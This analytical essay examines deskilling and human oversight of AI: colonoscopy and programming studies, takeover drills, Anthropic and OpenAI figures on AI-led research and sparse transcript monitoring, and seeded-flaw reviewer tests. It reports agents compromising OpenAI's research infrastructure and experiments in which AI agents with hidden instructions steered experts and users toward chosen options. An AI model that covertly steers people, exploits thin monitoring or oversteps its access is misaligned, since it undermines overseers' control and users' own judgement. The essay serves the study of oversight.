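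The fall was also very uneven. Detection dropped from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five women doctors and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men, though the men's drop could have been chance. The women did about a quarter of the procedures but accounted for roughly two-thirds of the overall fall. Detection also fell most at the two centres where it had started highest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, in which unusually high results are followed by more ordinary ones.

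The most serious objection is that the caseload changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of procedures in the study rose from 795 before the AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards, including those done with AI. The later patients were slightly younger and more of them were men. The researchers could adjust for age and sex, but they didn't know why 37% of the patients had been referred. They also had no record of how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, so they couldn't check whether busier doctors were hurrying.

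The procedures with AI strengthen this doubt. If the AI helped and nothing else had changed, the detection rate with it should have been above the earlier 28.4%, but it was 25.3%. A different mix of patients or a heavier workload could explain why the rates with and without AI were both below the earlier one. So could doctors searching less carefully in general, with the AI making up part of the difference when they used it. The study had no comparison centre without AI, so it can't show which explanation is right.

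Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against concluding that AI alone had caused the decline (Science Media Centre, *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*, 2025). The review *Augmentation or erosion* (2026) lists trends over time, the mix of patients and the season as other possible explanations.

In a letter, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accepted the study's result but disputed what it meant. They call it "skill reallocation" because a doctor who can rely on the AI to spot growths may pay more attention to exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding what to do about a growth. In their view, this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills people need when the AI is missing or wrong. They recommend scheduled practice without AI and separate audits of performance with and without it.

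In a reply printed with the letter, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori described their work as "hypothesis-generating" and called for rigorous trials to test whether the effect was real.

The most relevant follow-up, which Mori also worked on, is Pedersen et al. (2026), *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. At three Norwegian clinics, 13 doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of procedures before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rates were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. Neither group's rate differed significantly between the first and last phases once the analysis accounted for differences between doctors.

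The Norwegian result is reassuring, but it doesn't refute the Polish one. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall of about five percentage points. The Norwegian measure also leaves out polyps smaller than 5 mm, which are the easiest to miss. And the Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI altogether, while the Polish ones were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may disappear after doctors stop using AI.

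That would make sense if the Polish doctors had become less vigilant but hadn't forgotten anything. Three months is a short time to lose a skill built over decades. But a temporary effect would still matter when a doctor takes back a task, because a doctor whose AI fails mid-morning has to do well on the next patient. The Norwegian averages cover up to 260 procedures per doctor in the last phase, so a bad first day could go unnoticed in them.

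Pedersen and colleagues also discuss a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which doctors' detection without AI did not decline after AI was introduced. An editorial on that study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls it a "reassuring signal". But doctors can improve a lot in three years for other reasons, which could hide some loss of skill.

It is less clear what happens to doctors who learn with AI from the start. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, a 2026 meta-analysis of five trials, found that they detect more adenomas while the AI is on, and named their later performance without it as the priority for research. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a small Polish study of six doctors, reports that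 those who had trained with AI later did better, not worse, on measures of colonoscopy quality.

### Programmers who learn with an AI assistant

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised trial of learning with AI in programming. The participants were 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. More than half had at least seven years of coding experience. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half could use a chat assistant that could write the whole solution, and the others had only the instructions and web search. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

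The AI group averaged about 50% on the quiz and the other group about 67%, according to *How AI Assistance Impacts the Formation of Coding Skills*, a summary of the trial. Shen and Tamkin give the gap as 4.15 points out of 27 (p = 0.01), which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17 but still substantial. The AI group wasn't significantly faster on average, although everyone in it finished both tasks and four people in the other group didn't.

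The gap was largest on questions about finding and fixing errors, the skill that someone supervising AI-written code would need most, probably because the AI group had less practice at it. The typical participant with AI ran into one error during the tasks, while the typical participant without it ran into three and had to work out what had gone wrong.

Quiz scores varied with how participants used the assistant. Four participants only had it write the code. They finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, and scored 39%. Four others kept asking it to fix or check their code, and they were the slowest (31 minutes) and scored lowest (24%). The seven who asked only conceptual questions took 22 minutes and scored 65%, about the same as the group without AI. Two had it write code and then questioned it until they understood, and they scored 86%. This suggests that people can delegate the writing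 and still learn. But the participants chose their own approach, so those who asked good questions may have been better or keener programmers.

Unlike the Polish study, which is about skill that experts already had, the trial measures skill that people never acquired. The trial lasted about an hour. Participants received a flat fee and were told to work as fast as possible, so they had little reason to learn a library they might never use again. A programmer who needed Trio for her job might go back and learn it properly.

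### Whether an obsolete skill is worth keeping

Hardly anyone regrets that accountants no longer add long columns of figures by hand. If a machine is reliable, people could spend their time on something more useful than maintaining a skill they almost never need.

An invented example shows when this argument works. Suppose a surgeon does 200 robotic operations a year and the robot fails in one out of 500, so she has to take over once every two and a half years on average. Suppose also that she succeeds 95% of the time if she practises and 70% if she doesn't. Practice then prevents an average of one failed takeover every ten years. Whether the practice is worthwhile depends on how much of it she needs and how much harm a failed takeover does, which could range from a longer scar to a death.

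If the robot were ten times as reliable, she would take over only once in 25 years, so without practice she would probably be much worse than before. But even if she failed every time, practice would prevent only one failed takeover in about 26 years. Greater reliability makes each of the robot's failures more dangerous, but total harm still falls, because her success rate can't go below zero. In this example, the case for letting her lose the skill does get stronger as the robot improves.

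The calculation assumes that machines fail one at a time, but a faulty software update could stop every robot in a hospital on the same morning, leaving no colleague with a working robot to take over the patient. It also assumes that the skill is useful only in a breakdown. Surgeons also use what they know from operating to recognise a bad plan, which a robot can follow even if it never breaks down. An accountant can stop adding by hand and still see that a total is absurd, but it isn't obvious that a surgeon can give up operating and keep her judgement about operations. None of the studies of surgical skill tested this.

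A hospital can keep the ability to perform open surgery even if some of its surgeons lose it. One experienced open surgeon on call may be enough if patients can safely wait half an hour, but if they can wait only two minutes, someone who can take over has to be in the room.

### What a takeover drill should measure

In a takeover drill, the organisation switches the machine off or simulates a failure to see whether people can carry on. It should record whether they succeed, how long they take and how much practice they have had, because the result depends on all three together.

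The person succeeds if they complete the work to a standard set beforehand. The first attempt matters most, because nobody gets a practice run in a real failure. Later attempts show how quickly someone relearns, which is useful for planning refreshers but is a poor guide to how they would perform in an emergency.

Time matters because a takeover works only if

time to notice + time to take over < time until serious harm.

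Suppose a bleeding patient has five minutes. A team that notices after one minute and needs three to move the robot away and control the bleeding passes. If it takes three minutes to notice, the same team fails, although its surgical skill hasn't changed. An announced drill leaves out the time to notice, so at least some drills should come as a surprise. (Whether people notice subtler errors in a machine's work needs a different test.)

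The drill should also record how long ago the person last did the work without the machine. With enough results, a hospital could see how success falls as that gap grows and schedule refreshers accordingly. If success stayed above 90% for three months and then dropped to 75% by six months, quarterly practice would be sensible. But a drill is also practice, so frequent testing can make a team look better prepared than colleagues who are never tested.

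A few successful takeovers are weak evidence that people have kept their skills. To be reasonably confident that takeovers fail less than 5% of the time, a hospital would need to see 59 successes in a row, because a team that fails 5% of the time has a slightly less than 5% chance of such a streak. No surgeon will do 59 drills, so hospitals would have to pool results across people and accept that they know less about any individual.

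Organisers also have to make sure that people aren't using AI when they are supposed to work without it. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people in the no-AI group used it anyway, and about 25% still did after explicit warnings. The researchers eventually moved to a platform where they could watch recordings of participants' screens.

Practising without the machine can harm real patients if the machine improves their care. In the Polish study, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of procedures with AI and 22.4% without it, so some patients on the AI-free days may have been worse off. Simulators avoid this risk, but their scores may not match performance in an operation. If hospitals share planned open operations among the surgeons who need practice, these are a good alternative, because the patients need open surgery anyway.

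### Taking over from AI agents

Taking over from an AI agent is usually different from converting an operation, where the surgeon returns to a procedure she was taught. A programmer who takes over from a coding agent may face thousands of lines that no one has read, and she has to understand them before she can change anything. Shen and Tamkin tested participants on code the participants had just produced themselves, with a chat assistant that responded only when asked. The study didn't test an agent, but Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning further because they require even less participation.

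People may lack the time to take back a task even if they keep the skills. If a company runs thousands of agents at once, its staff couldn't do all that work by hand. The forty-hour overseer has the same problem on a smaller scale.

Unlike surgeons, software teams can often return to an earlier version that worked. The most useful drill might therefore be to switch the agents off on an ordinary working day, introduce a fault into a test copy, and time how long people take to find it or restore the last good version. The operator in Ferris and Bonilla's case would fail a drill that required her to rewrite the platform herself, but she might be able to restore a backup if one existed, which some of her monitors had failed to check.

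## Company records of how much work AI agents do

AI companies' internal records show how much work AI agents already do, while a takeover drill shows what people can still do without automation. The records can be very detailed because agents log their steps. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading AI companies, published figures from their own records. Most of the figures are about AI research, where agents help build the next generation of AI systems.

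### A task list for AI research

Measuring how much of a job AI does requires a list of the job's tasks. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, is a first attempt to make such a list for AI research. O\*NET is a database of about 1,000 American jobs that economists use to track automation, but its task descriptions are too vague for this purpose. For example, the first task it lists for computer researchers is to analyse problems and develop solutions involving hardware and software, which could describe almost any of their work.

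Epoch AI's list has more than sixty tasks in six categories: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Under "running", for example, someone watches a training run, in which a model learns from data, and catches problems as they appear. If AI seemed likely to take over two parts of a task at very different times, Epoch AI split the task. It then rated how far current AI automates each one:

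| Level | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing useful | All of the work |
| 1 | Helps occasionally, for example with looking things up | The work, in the same way as before |
| 2, assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Mostly drive the work and review everything |
| 3, collaborates | "large chunks under close human direction" | Make the calls and stitch the pieces together |
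| 4, leads | "most of the task end to end from a high-level ask" | Supervise, correct the course and approve outputs |
| 5, autonomous | The whole task, end to end | Little or nothing |

An AI-led task is one at level 4. The step from level 3 to level 4 matters most for control, because a person makes the choices along the way at level 3 but mainly judges the output at level 4. Pistillo and colleagues think this change plausibly means that people no longer make the detailed decisions. A person can still be in control of a level 4 task if she understands the output well enough to reject it, but the scale, like the surgical ones, doesn't measure whether she does.

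Epoch AI describes its ratings as "quite subjective", and warns that a list based on how people work now could miss progress that AI systems make in some other way. Pistillo and colleagues point out that the list includes choosing the next experiment and committing a lot of computing power to a project, but not deciding whether to relax the monitoring of AI agents. A company could delegate that decision completely without changing its ratings.

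### Anthropic's index

Anthropic applied this scale to its own research in September 2026. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the research AI does, how well people oversee the agents, and how the company divides its computing power. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method.

Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from a sample of work records, Slack messages and other internal documents from July 2026. It sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 entries, 378 of them in the most detailed categories. Claude, its own AI model, then investigated how the company carried out these tasks and how much AI took part. A separate Claude grader assigned the levels of AI involvement.

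In this index, AI-led work rose from under 1% in February 2026 to about 26% in August. In August, more than 90% of the measured work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5. Subtracting the AI-led share leaves at least about 64% at level 3, so most of the work was still the kind in which people make the decisions.

The AI-led share can jump even if each task changes only a little. If 25 tasks out of 100 move from level 3 to level 4 and nothing else changes, the share could go from 1% to 26%, while the average level rises by only a quarter of a point. The share can also stay the same when many tasks change, as it would if 60 tasks moved from level 2 to level 3.

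Any share of tasks also depends on how the work is divided into tasks. If a project has four tasks and AI leads one, the share is 25%. If that task is split into four, AI leads four out of seven, or 57%, even though nobody is working differently. To compare February with August fairly, Anthropic would need a task list that suits both months, but it drew its sample from July.

Claude also graded work that Claude had done. Using a separate copy as the grader helps less than it seems to, because two copies of a model may make the same mistakes. Even unbiased mistakes could distort the result. Suppose 20 tasks in 100 are really at level 4 and 70 are at level 3, and the grader mistakes one in ten of each for the other level. It would report 18 + 7 = 25 AI-led tasks instead of 20, because there are more level 3 tasks to get wrong.

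The February figure is some evidence against errors of that size. If many tasks were already at level 3 by then, a grader making such errors would have put far more than 1% of the work at level 4. But there may have been more borderline tasks by August, and those are the hardest to grade. Anthropic could check by asking people to grade a few hundred of the tasks without seeing Claude's answers.

### What an average of 26% can hide

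Pistillo and colleagues warn that a company-wide share can hide a line of research in which AI leads every task. To see how, take 100 tasks in four research lines of 25, with 26 of the tasks AI-led:

| Research line | AI-led tasks if spread evenly | AI-led tasks if concentrated |
|---|---|---|
| A | 7 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| B | 7 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| C | 6 of 25 | 0 of 25 |
| D | 6 of 25 | 0 of 25 |
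| All four | 26 of 100 | 26 of 100 |

If the AI-led tasks are spread evenly, people still direct at least 18 of the 25 tasks in each line. Because they make choices along the way, they would have a decent chance of noticing that an earlier result made no sense. In the concentrated case, AI takes every task in line A from a short request to a finished output. People still approve the outputs, as level 4 requires, but nobody has made the detailed choices that would help them judge one. This matters a lot if line A tests whether new models are safe, but much less if it tidies up charts.

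The company could move from the first pattern to the second within a month and report 26% both times. If AI led all 25 tasks in line A and none anywhere else, the reported share would even fall, to 25%.

An even spread of AI-led tasks across the lines can also be misleading. Suppose each of the four lines has one task in which somebody chooses the next experiment, and AI leads all four of those tasks. They are only four of the 26 AI-led tasks, and people still direct most of the work in every line, but AI proposes the direction of all the work.

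Anthropic could publish a share for each of its 378 detailed categories, but Pistillo and colleagues report that it has released only aggregate shares. Its reasons may be commercial. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the outside evaluators found most informative, to remove information that could help competitors. Anthropic says it plans to have independent evaluators from several organisations work inside the company and monitor figures like these.

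### Fifty transcripts a week

IT之家 describes the two automated systems behind Anthropic's oversight figures. One checks an agent's actions before they happen and can block or change them. Of the more than a billion agent decisions from August 2026 that Anthropic analysed, this system blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000 in total. The low rate could mean that agents rarely try anything dangerous, or that the system misses most of the dangerous actions they try.

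The other system reads transcripts, the records of what agents have already done. It flags about 100,000 a week, and people read the 50 or so with the highest priority. Since the flags amount to one or two transcripts in every thousand, Pistillo and colleagues infer that there are roughly 50 to 100 million transcripts a week and that people read at most about one in a million.

Such a small fraction could be enough if serious problems were rare and always ranked at the top of the list. The number 50 matters more than the fraction because it limits how many problems people can confirm this way. In a week with 60 serious cases, at least ten would go unread even if the software ranked every transcript perfectly. It isn't clear how well the software ranks them. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic's statement that it "did not run extensive evaluations" of the summarising and human review steps.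 The flagging figures also cover only the company's most-used internal platform.

The same paper's summary puts the point too strongly. It states that people review less than 0.01% of agent activity, a cautious figure for both Anthropic and OpenAI. The paper later specifies that this is the share that reaches *dedicated* safety reviewers. The figure leaves out any reading by the employees who asked for the work, who may well read what the agent produces.

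Employees can't read everything their agents write. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, interactive agents were working six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read all their agents' output.

Wilmers and colleagues report that employees respond with "meta-work", such as building tools that show what the agents are doing. This uses scarce attention sensibly, but it makes people dependent on the tools. The operator in Ferris and Bonilla's case relied on monitors that never checked whether a usable backup existed. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an employee says that on days when everything breaks, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

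### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that before June 2026, the agents in the company's research organisation ran for fewer total hours than its people worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday, and Pistillo and colleagues put the figure at 5.7 for November. Use is very uneven. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at public prices, while someone at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000.

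OpenAI's 3.1 and Anthropic's six to one, both from the same month, measure different things. Anthropic counted interactive agents across the company, while OpenAI counted agent runtime in its research organisation. An hour of agent time also isn't equivalent to an hour of human work, since ten agents may be trying the same thing. Each company chose measures that suited its own records, so their figures don't show which company has delegated more.

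OpenAI also sorted its agents' output into the categories on Epoch AI's list, measuring it in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. In January, most of the output was code for research and infrastructure. By August, every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal share.

The token counts are weaker evidence that people do the planning than they seem, because they only measure the length of the output. Suppose an agent writes 50 tokens recommending the next experiment and then 10,000 tokens of code to run it. Planning is about 0.5% of the output, but if the researcher accepts the recommendation, those 50 tokens determine what the other 10,000 are for. OpenAI states that people set research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems. The token counts are consistent with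 that, but they would be much the same if researchers were accepting most of the agents' suggestions.

The figures on interventions are more useful. Over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention, so agents usually needed some steering on long tasks. However, an AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, which are probably also the hardest for a human reviewer to judge. The records cover most, but not all, of the agents' use.

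In a later set of OpenAI figures, agents' performance varied greatly with the type of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a model after training). A manager who used the 46% figure to set one level of supervision for all tasks would watch some too closely and others far too little.

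### How far execution, review and decisions have gone

Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, a safety organisation, use the companies' figures to compare how far the companies have delegated execution, review and decisions to AI agents. They have delegated execution the most. Before February 2025, Claude wrote a few per cent of the code that Anthropic merged. Anthropic puts the share at more than 80% in May 2026, and by November it was above 90%.

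AI agents are also doing more of the code review. An automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change to Anthropic's code before it can be merged. In a retrospective test, Anthropic found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. Human engineers had missed all of these bugs, so adding the reviewer is worthwhile. The test doesn't show what would happen if Claude replaced the human reviewers, because it didn't include the bugs that people had caught. Pistillo and colleagues infer that between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 of the agents' coding sessions at OpenAI went on to further review.

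Companies have handed decisions to agents less than other kinds of work, and the evidence that this is changing comes mostly from experiments. In one experiment, Anthropic had a group of agents work on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, which is an open problem in AI safety. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week, and the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

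Anthropic also looked at 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had gone in an unhelpful direction. It gave various models the work up to that point and had them suggest a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then compared each suggestion with what the researcher had done. It rated the suggestion better 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for the best model of April 2026. Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the human choice could have been better, so these results don't show that Claude usually chooses better than researchers. But people who see suggestions improve like this have a good reason to accept more of them.

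In their summary, Pistillo and colleagues conclude from the rise to 26% that companies are increasingly handing over important decisions, such as safety assessments. The figure can't support that conclusion, because a task can be AI-led even when a person has set the goal and approves the result. They also write later in the paper that senior people still make the consequential decisions.

One episode at OpenAI is direct evidence that people there could still stop the agents' work. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company temporarily shut down a service it used for training. It also paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning (training by reward) of its latest models intended for release. In August it restricted its Astra models further, and their computing power fell by 59% in a week. Researchers moved much of that computing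 power to other models, which offset about 85% of the drop. People could therefore halt a particular kind of work at short notice, but it is less clear that they could have reduced the total amount of agent work for long.

Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic as reporting that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for a person. Without those waits, a session could finish about five times as fast, which creates pressure to delegate more decisions.

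### How experienced users supervise

A coding agent normally asks permission before actions like running a command or changing a file. The user can answer each request, or reduce the waiting by turning on automatic approval and interrupting the agent if something looks wrong.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, from February 2026, compared people with different amounts of experience of Claude Code, its coding agent. New users switched on full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions of experience in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the work an agent does between one message from the user and the next.) Anthropic interprets this to mean that experienced users supervise no less than new users, but step in when needed instead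 of checking each action.

The first half of this interpretation is well supported. Someone who approves every action can refuse a bad one before it happens, so they seldom have to interrupt. The higher interruption rate among people who switch on automatic approval suggests that many of them are still watching.

It is harder to tell whether experienced users supervise as much as new ones. The interruption rate doesn't count refusals by people who approve actions one at a time, so it can't be used to compare how much checking each group does in total. Experienced users may also let the agent do more in each turn. Turns did get longer at Anthropic. In 200,000 internal transcripts from February and August 2025, the longest run of consecutive actions rose from 9.8 to 21.2 on average, according to OwnYourAI, a website that reproduces the study. If a new user's turn contains 10 actions and an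 experienced user's contains 20, the experienced user interrupts nearly twice as often per turn but slightly less often per action (4.5 times in 1,000 actions, compared with 5 for the new user).

People who have reached 750 sessions are also people who didn't give up. They may have been more attentive from the start, or may be working on harder problems that need more interruptions. To separate these explanations from the effect of experience, Anthropic would have to follow the same people over time and compare similar tasks.

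The figures for Anthropic's own staff show the opposite trend. *How AI is Transforming Work at Anthropic*, a summary of that study, reports that human turns per task fell from 6.2 to 4.1 in the 2025 transcripts. Anthropic adds that the rate at which staff correct, redirect or take over from Claude has been falling for a year, even on the hardest tasks. These findings are compatible with the February study because it compared users with different amounts of experience, while these figures follow one workplace as the models improved. But the staff figures are ambiguous in the same way as a falling override rate.

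As evidence that the fall is due to better work, Anthropic cites Claude's success rate on the most open-ended tasks, which reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Claude again judged success, which is partly defined as the session not requiring corrections. A user who stopped noticing errors would make fewer corrections, which could raise the measured success rate. Planting the same errors in work reviewed by new and experienced users would show which group catches more.

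## Studies of people who approve and supervise AI work

Approving an agent's work gives a person control only if she would have answered differently to a different proposal. Approval records can't show whether she would, because they contain only the proposals the agent made, so researchers have to change the proposal and see whether her answer changes.

### Fifty analysts and a coin

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) starts from the common assumption that when experts use AI agents, the agent writes the code and runs the numbers, but the expert makes the decisions that matter. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, tested this assumption in a randomised trial with 50 people who practise causal inference (estimating what effect something had).

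All 50 participants could program in Python or R and had passed a test on causal inference, and 90% rated themselves proficient or expert, according to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a Chinese news report. But nearly a third had worked in analysis for two years or less, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the trial.

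Each participant acted as lead analyst for an invented farming cooperative. About 40% of its members had signed up for an advice service, and the board wanted to know whether to extend the service to every farm or discontinue it. To be worth extending, it had to raise productivity by about 3–4%, but the board hadn't defined productivity. Participants spent about an hour on the analysis with Claude Code and had to make four decisions along the way, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists:

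| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| How to compare farms | By how much each farm changed after joining | Directly, with adjustments for other differences |
| Which farms to assess | Those that enrolled | The whole membership |
| How to weight the farms | All equally | By how much they produce |

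A competent analyst could defend either option in each row. But each choice could move the estimated benefit by several percentage points, enough to determine whether the service met the board's threshold.

A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each participant and each decision. Hidden instructions told the agent to argue for that option honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its mind if the data clearly supported the other option. A fifth flip did the same for the final recommendation. Herdagdelen and colleagues then compared people whose agent favoured one option with those whose agent favoured the other, so the trial measures the effect of the agent's preference, not the effect of using AI.

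On the four analytical decisions, participants chose the option their agent favoured 86% of the time. If the agent had no influence, the figure would be about 50%. Some of these choices would have been the same without the agent. Suppose that participants either followed the agent or decided independently, with an even chance of choosing either option. Then they followed the agent in 72% of decisions and matched its preference by chance in half of the other 28% (72 + 14 = 86). Herdagdelen and colleagues estimate the same effect directly, finding that reversing the agent's preference changed the probability that people chose a given option by 72 percentage points.

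The agent's direct influence on the final recommendation was much smaller, at 17 points, and could have been chance (p = 0.069). However, the agent's four earlier preferences alone predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or discontinue the service, compared with 61% from always guessing the more common answer. An analyst could therefore ignore the agent's opinion of the service and still reach the conclusion that its earlier suggestions led to. This is a simple example of the small delegation problem, because each of the four steps was defensible but the result depended on who chose them. The prediction comes from an exploratory analysis, so it needs repeating before anyone relies on the exact figure.

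### Why the analysts did not notice

Participants remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. But when they explained their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent at all. According to KIberblick, nobody suspected that the agent's preferences were assigned. People who had followed the agent on every decision were as confident in their recommendation as everyone else. Asking reviewers is therefore a poor way to find out whether they exercised their own judgement.

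The agent swayed participants without needing to deceive them. In 77% of decisions it gave its view before the participant took a position, and it rarely explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other option. In 39% of decisions the participant neither took a side nor asked about alternatives. Even participants who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed.

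This doesn't show that the analysts would have accepted a bad suggestion. Both options were reasonable, and an analyst with no strong preference may sensibly take the suggested one. Herdagdelen and colleagues also can't tell who was persuaded and who just went along. The trial used a single task with synthetic data, in a subject new to the participants. The researchers registered their analysis plan after the first 17 people had started.

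The least realistic feature is that the agent was told to take sides, but ordinary agents have preferences too. When the researchers ran the agent without assigned preferences, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. It may not argue for them as hard, but everyone who uses it gets the same preferences. If ten teams analyse a question with the same agent and agree, their conclusions may look like ten independent opinions when they are closer to one. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that the researchers warn of this kind of false consensus.

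The same article also reports results that favor using the agent. Eleven other recruits chose to work without AI, and 55% of their analyses had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with the agent. Their median time was 90 minutes, compared with 65 with the agent. Because these 11 people chose their own condition, they may have differed from the others in skill or effort. Still, when an analyst uses an agent, a board could plausibly get a sounder analysis that reflects less of the analyst's own judgement.

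*The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) describes another experiment, in which some options really were worse. Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues had 233 people rate four options before and after consulting an AI adviser. The decisions were everyday ones, such as choosing a fitness tracker or dealing with a fight with a friend. Some advisers had hidden instructions to promote an inferior option. These advisers multiplied the odds that people would prefer it by roughly five to eight, and shifted preferences in the financial decisions by up to 38 percentage points.

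In those financial decisions, 97.5% of people called the neutral adviser helpful, 87% said the same of an adviser with a hidden goal, and 79% did when that adviser also used established influence tactics. The participants were making their own choices, not reviewing work in their own field, so experts might do better. But a company that judged its agents by user satisfaction would see only a modest difference between an adviser that helps people and one that works against them.

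### What a planted error reveals

A high approval rate is as ambiguous as a low override rate, because the proposals may be good. Take two teams that each review 100 proposals and never refuse a good one:

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Bad proposals | 3 | 10 |
| Share of bad proposals caught | 100% | 30% |
| Proposals approved | 97 | 97 |
| Bad proposals approved | 0 | 7 |

The approval records look identical. Aghion and Tirole's uninformed principal, who approves whatever she can't judge, would score slightly higher than either team.

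A seeded-flaw test distinguishes Team A from Team B. Someone plants known errors in otherwise ordinary-looking work, records where they are, counts how many the reviewers catch, and removes the rest before they do any harm. If each team gets 20 planted errors of the same kind as the real ones, Team A should catch all of them and Team B about six. Mitchell and colleagues call such errors canaries, and suggest that an organisation could give reviewers who miss them a break, a different task or more training.

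Airports have used tests like this for decades. Software adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag, then tells the screener whether she caught it. Undercover inspectors also try to carry mock weapons through checkpoints. In 2015, ABC News reported that inspectors from the US Department of Homeland Security had succeeded in 67 of 70 attempts. American screeners found more than 2,600 real guns in carry-on bags that year, but that count doesn't include the guns they missed. The inspectors knew how the checkpoints worked, so screeners would probably have caught ordinary passengers with guns more often.

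Medical laboratories in the United States must take regular tests of this kind. For most types of analysis, an outside organisation sends a laboratory five samples three times a year, and the laboratory must usually get at least four right each time. A laboratory that keeps failing can lose permission to do that analysis. One round is a weak test, since a laboratory that is right only 70% of the time would pass it 53% of the time. Repetition makes up for much of this weakness, because the same laboratory would pass all three rounds in a year only about 15% of the time.

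These laboratories know which samples are tests. To see whether that mattered, the US Centers for Disease Control sent disguised samples to 13 laboratories that tested urine for drugs. *Crisis in Drug Testing* (1985) reported that some laboratories missed every sample that contained cocaine, and concluded that laboratories took more care with samples they knew to be tests.

People who review AI work would probably do the same. If planted errors are easy to recognise or arrive on a predictable schedule, reviewers will learn to look for tests. The results then show what reviewers can catch when they are trying. That is useful to know, but their usual performance may be much worse.

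### How many planted errors are enough

Suppose reviewers catch 6 of 20 planted flaws. Their detection rate is 30%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 15% to 52%. If the reviewers had caught 10 of 20 a year earlier, nobody could say with confidence that they had got worse.

Small tests are likely to miss a real decline. If the true detection rate fell from 50% to 30%, two tests with 20 flaws each would have only about a one-in-four chance of showing a statistically significant difference. Each test would need about 93 flaws to raise that chance to 80%. With 60 of 200 flaws detected, the interval around 30% narrows to between 24% and 37%.

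These calculations treat each planted flaw as independent evidence. If one careful reviewer catches all six and three colleagues catch none, nobody on the team has a catch rate near the 30% average, and the interval understates the uncertainty about how a new reviewer would do.

Planting more flaws also changes how people review. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching cluttered images for a tool missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. Reviewers who see a planted error every few minutes will probably stay more alert than they would if errors were rare. An organisation could imitate rare errors by planting a flaw in one item out of 100, but it would then need 9,300 reviews to get 93 results.

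This takes a long time for small groups of reviewers. People at Anthropic read roughly 50 flagged transcripts each week. If one in ten contained a planted flaw, the company would need about 19 weeks to collect 93 results, and the agents and their work could be quite different by then. One solution is to pool results across similar teams. Another is to plant a few flaws every week and follow the running total of results, a method manufacturers use to detect slow drift, instead of waiting for one large test.

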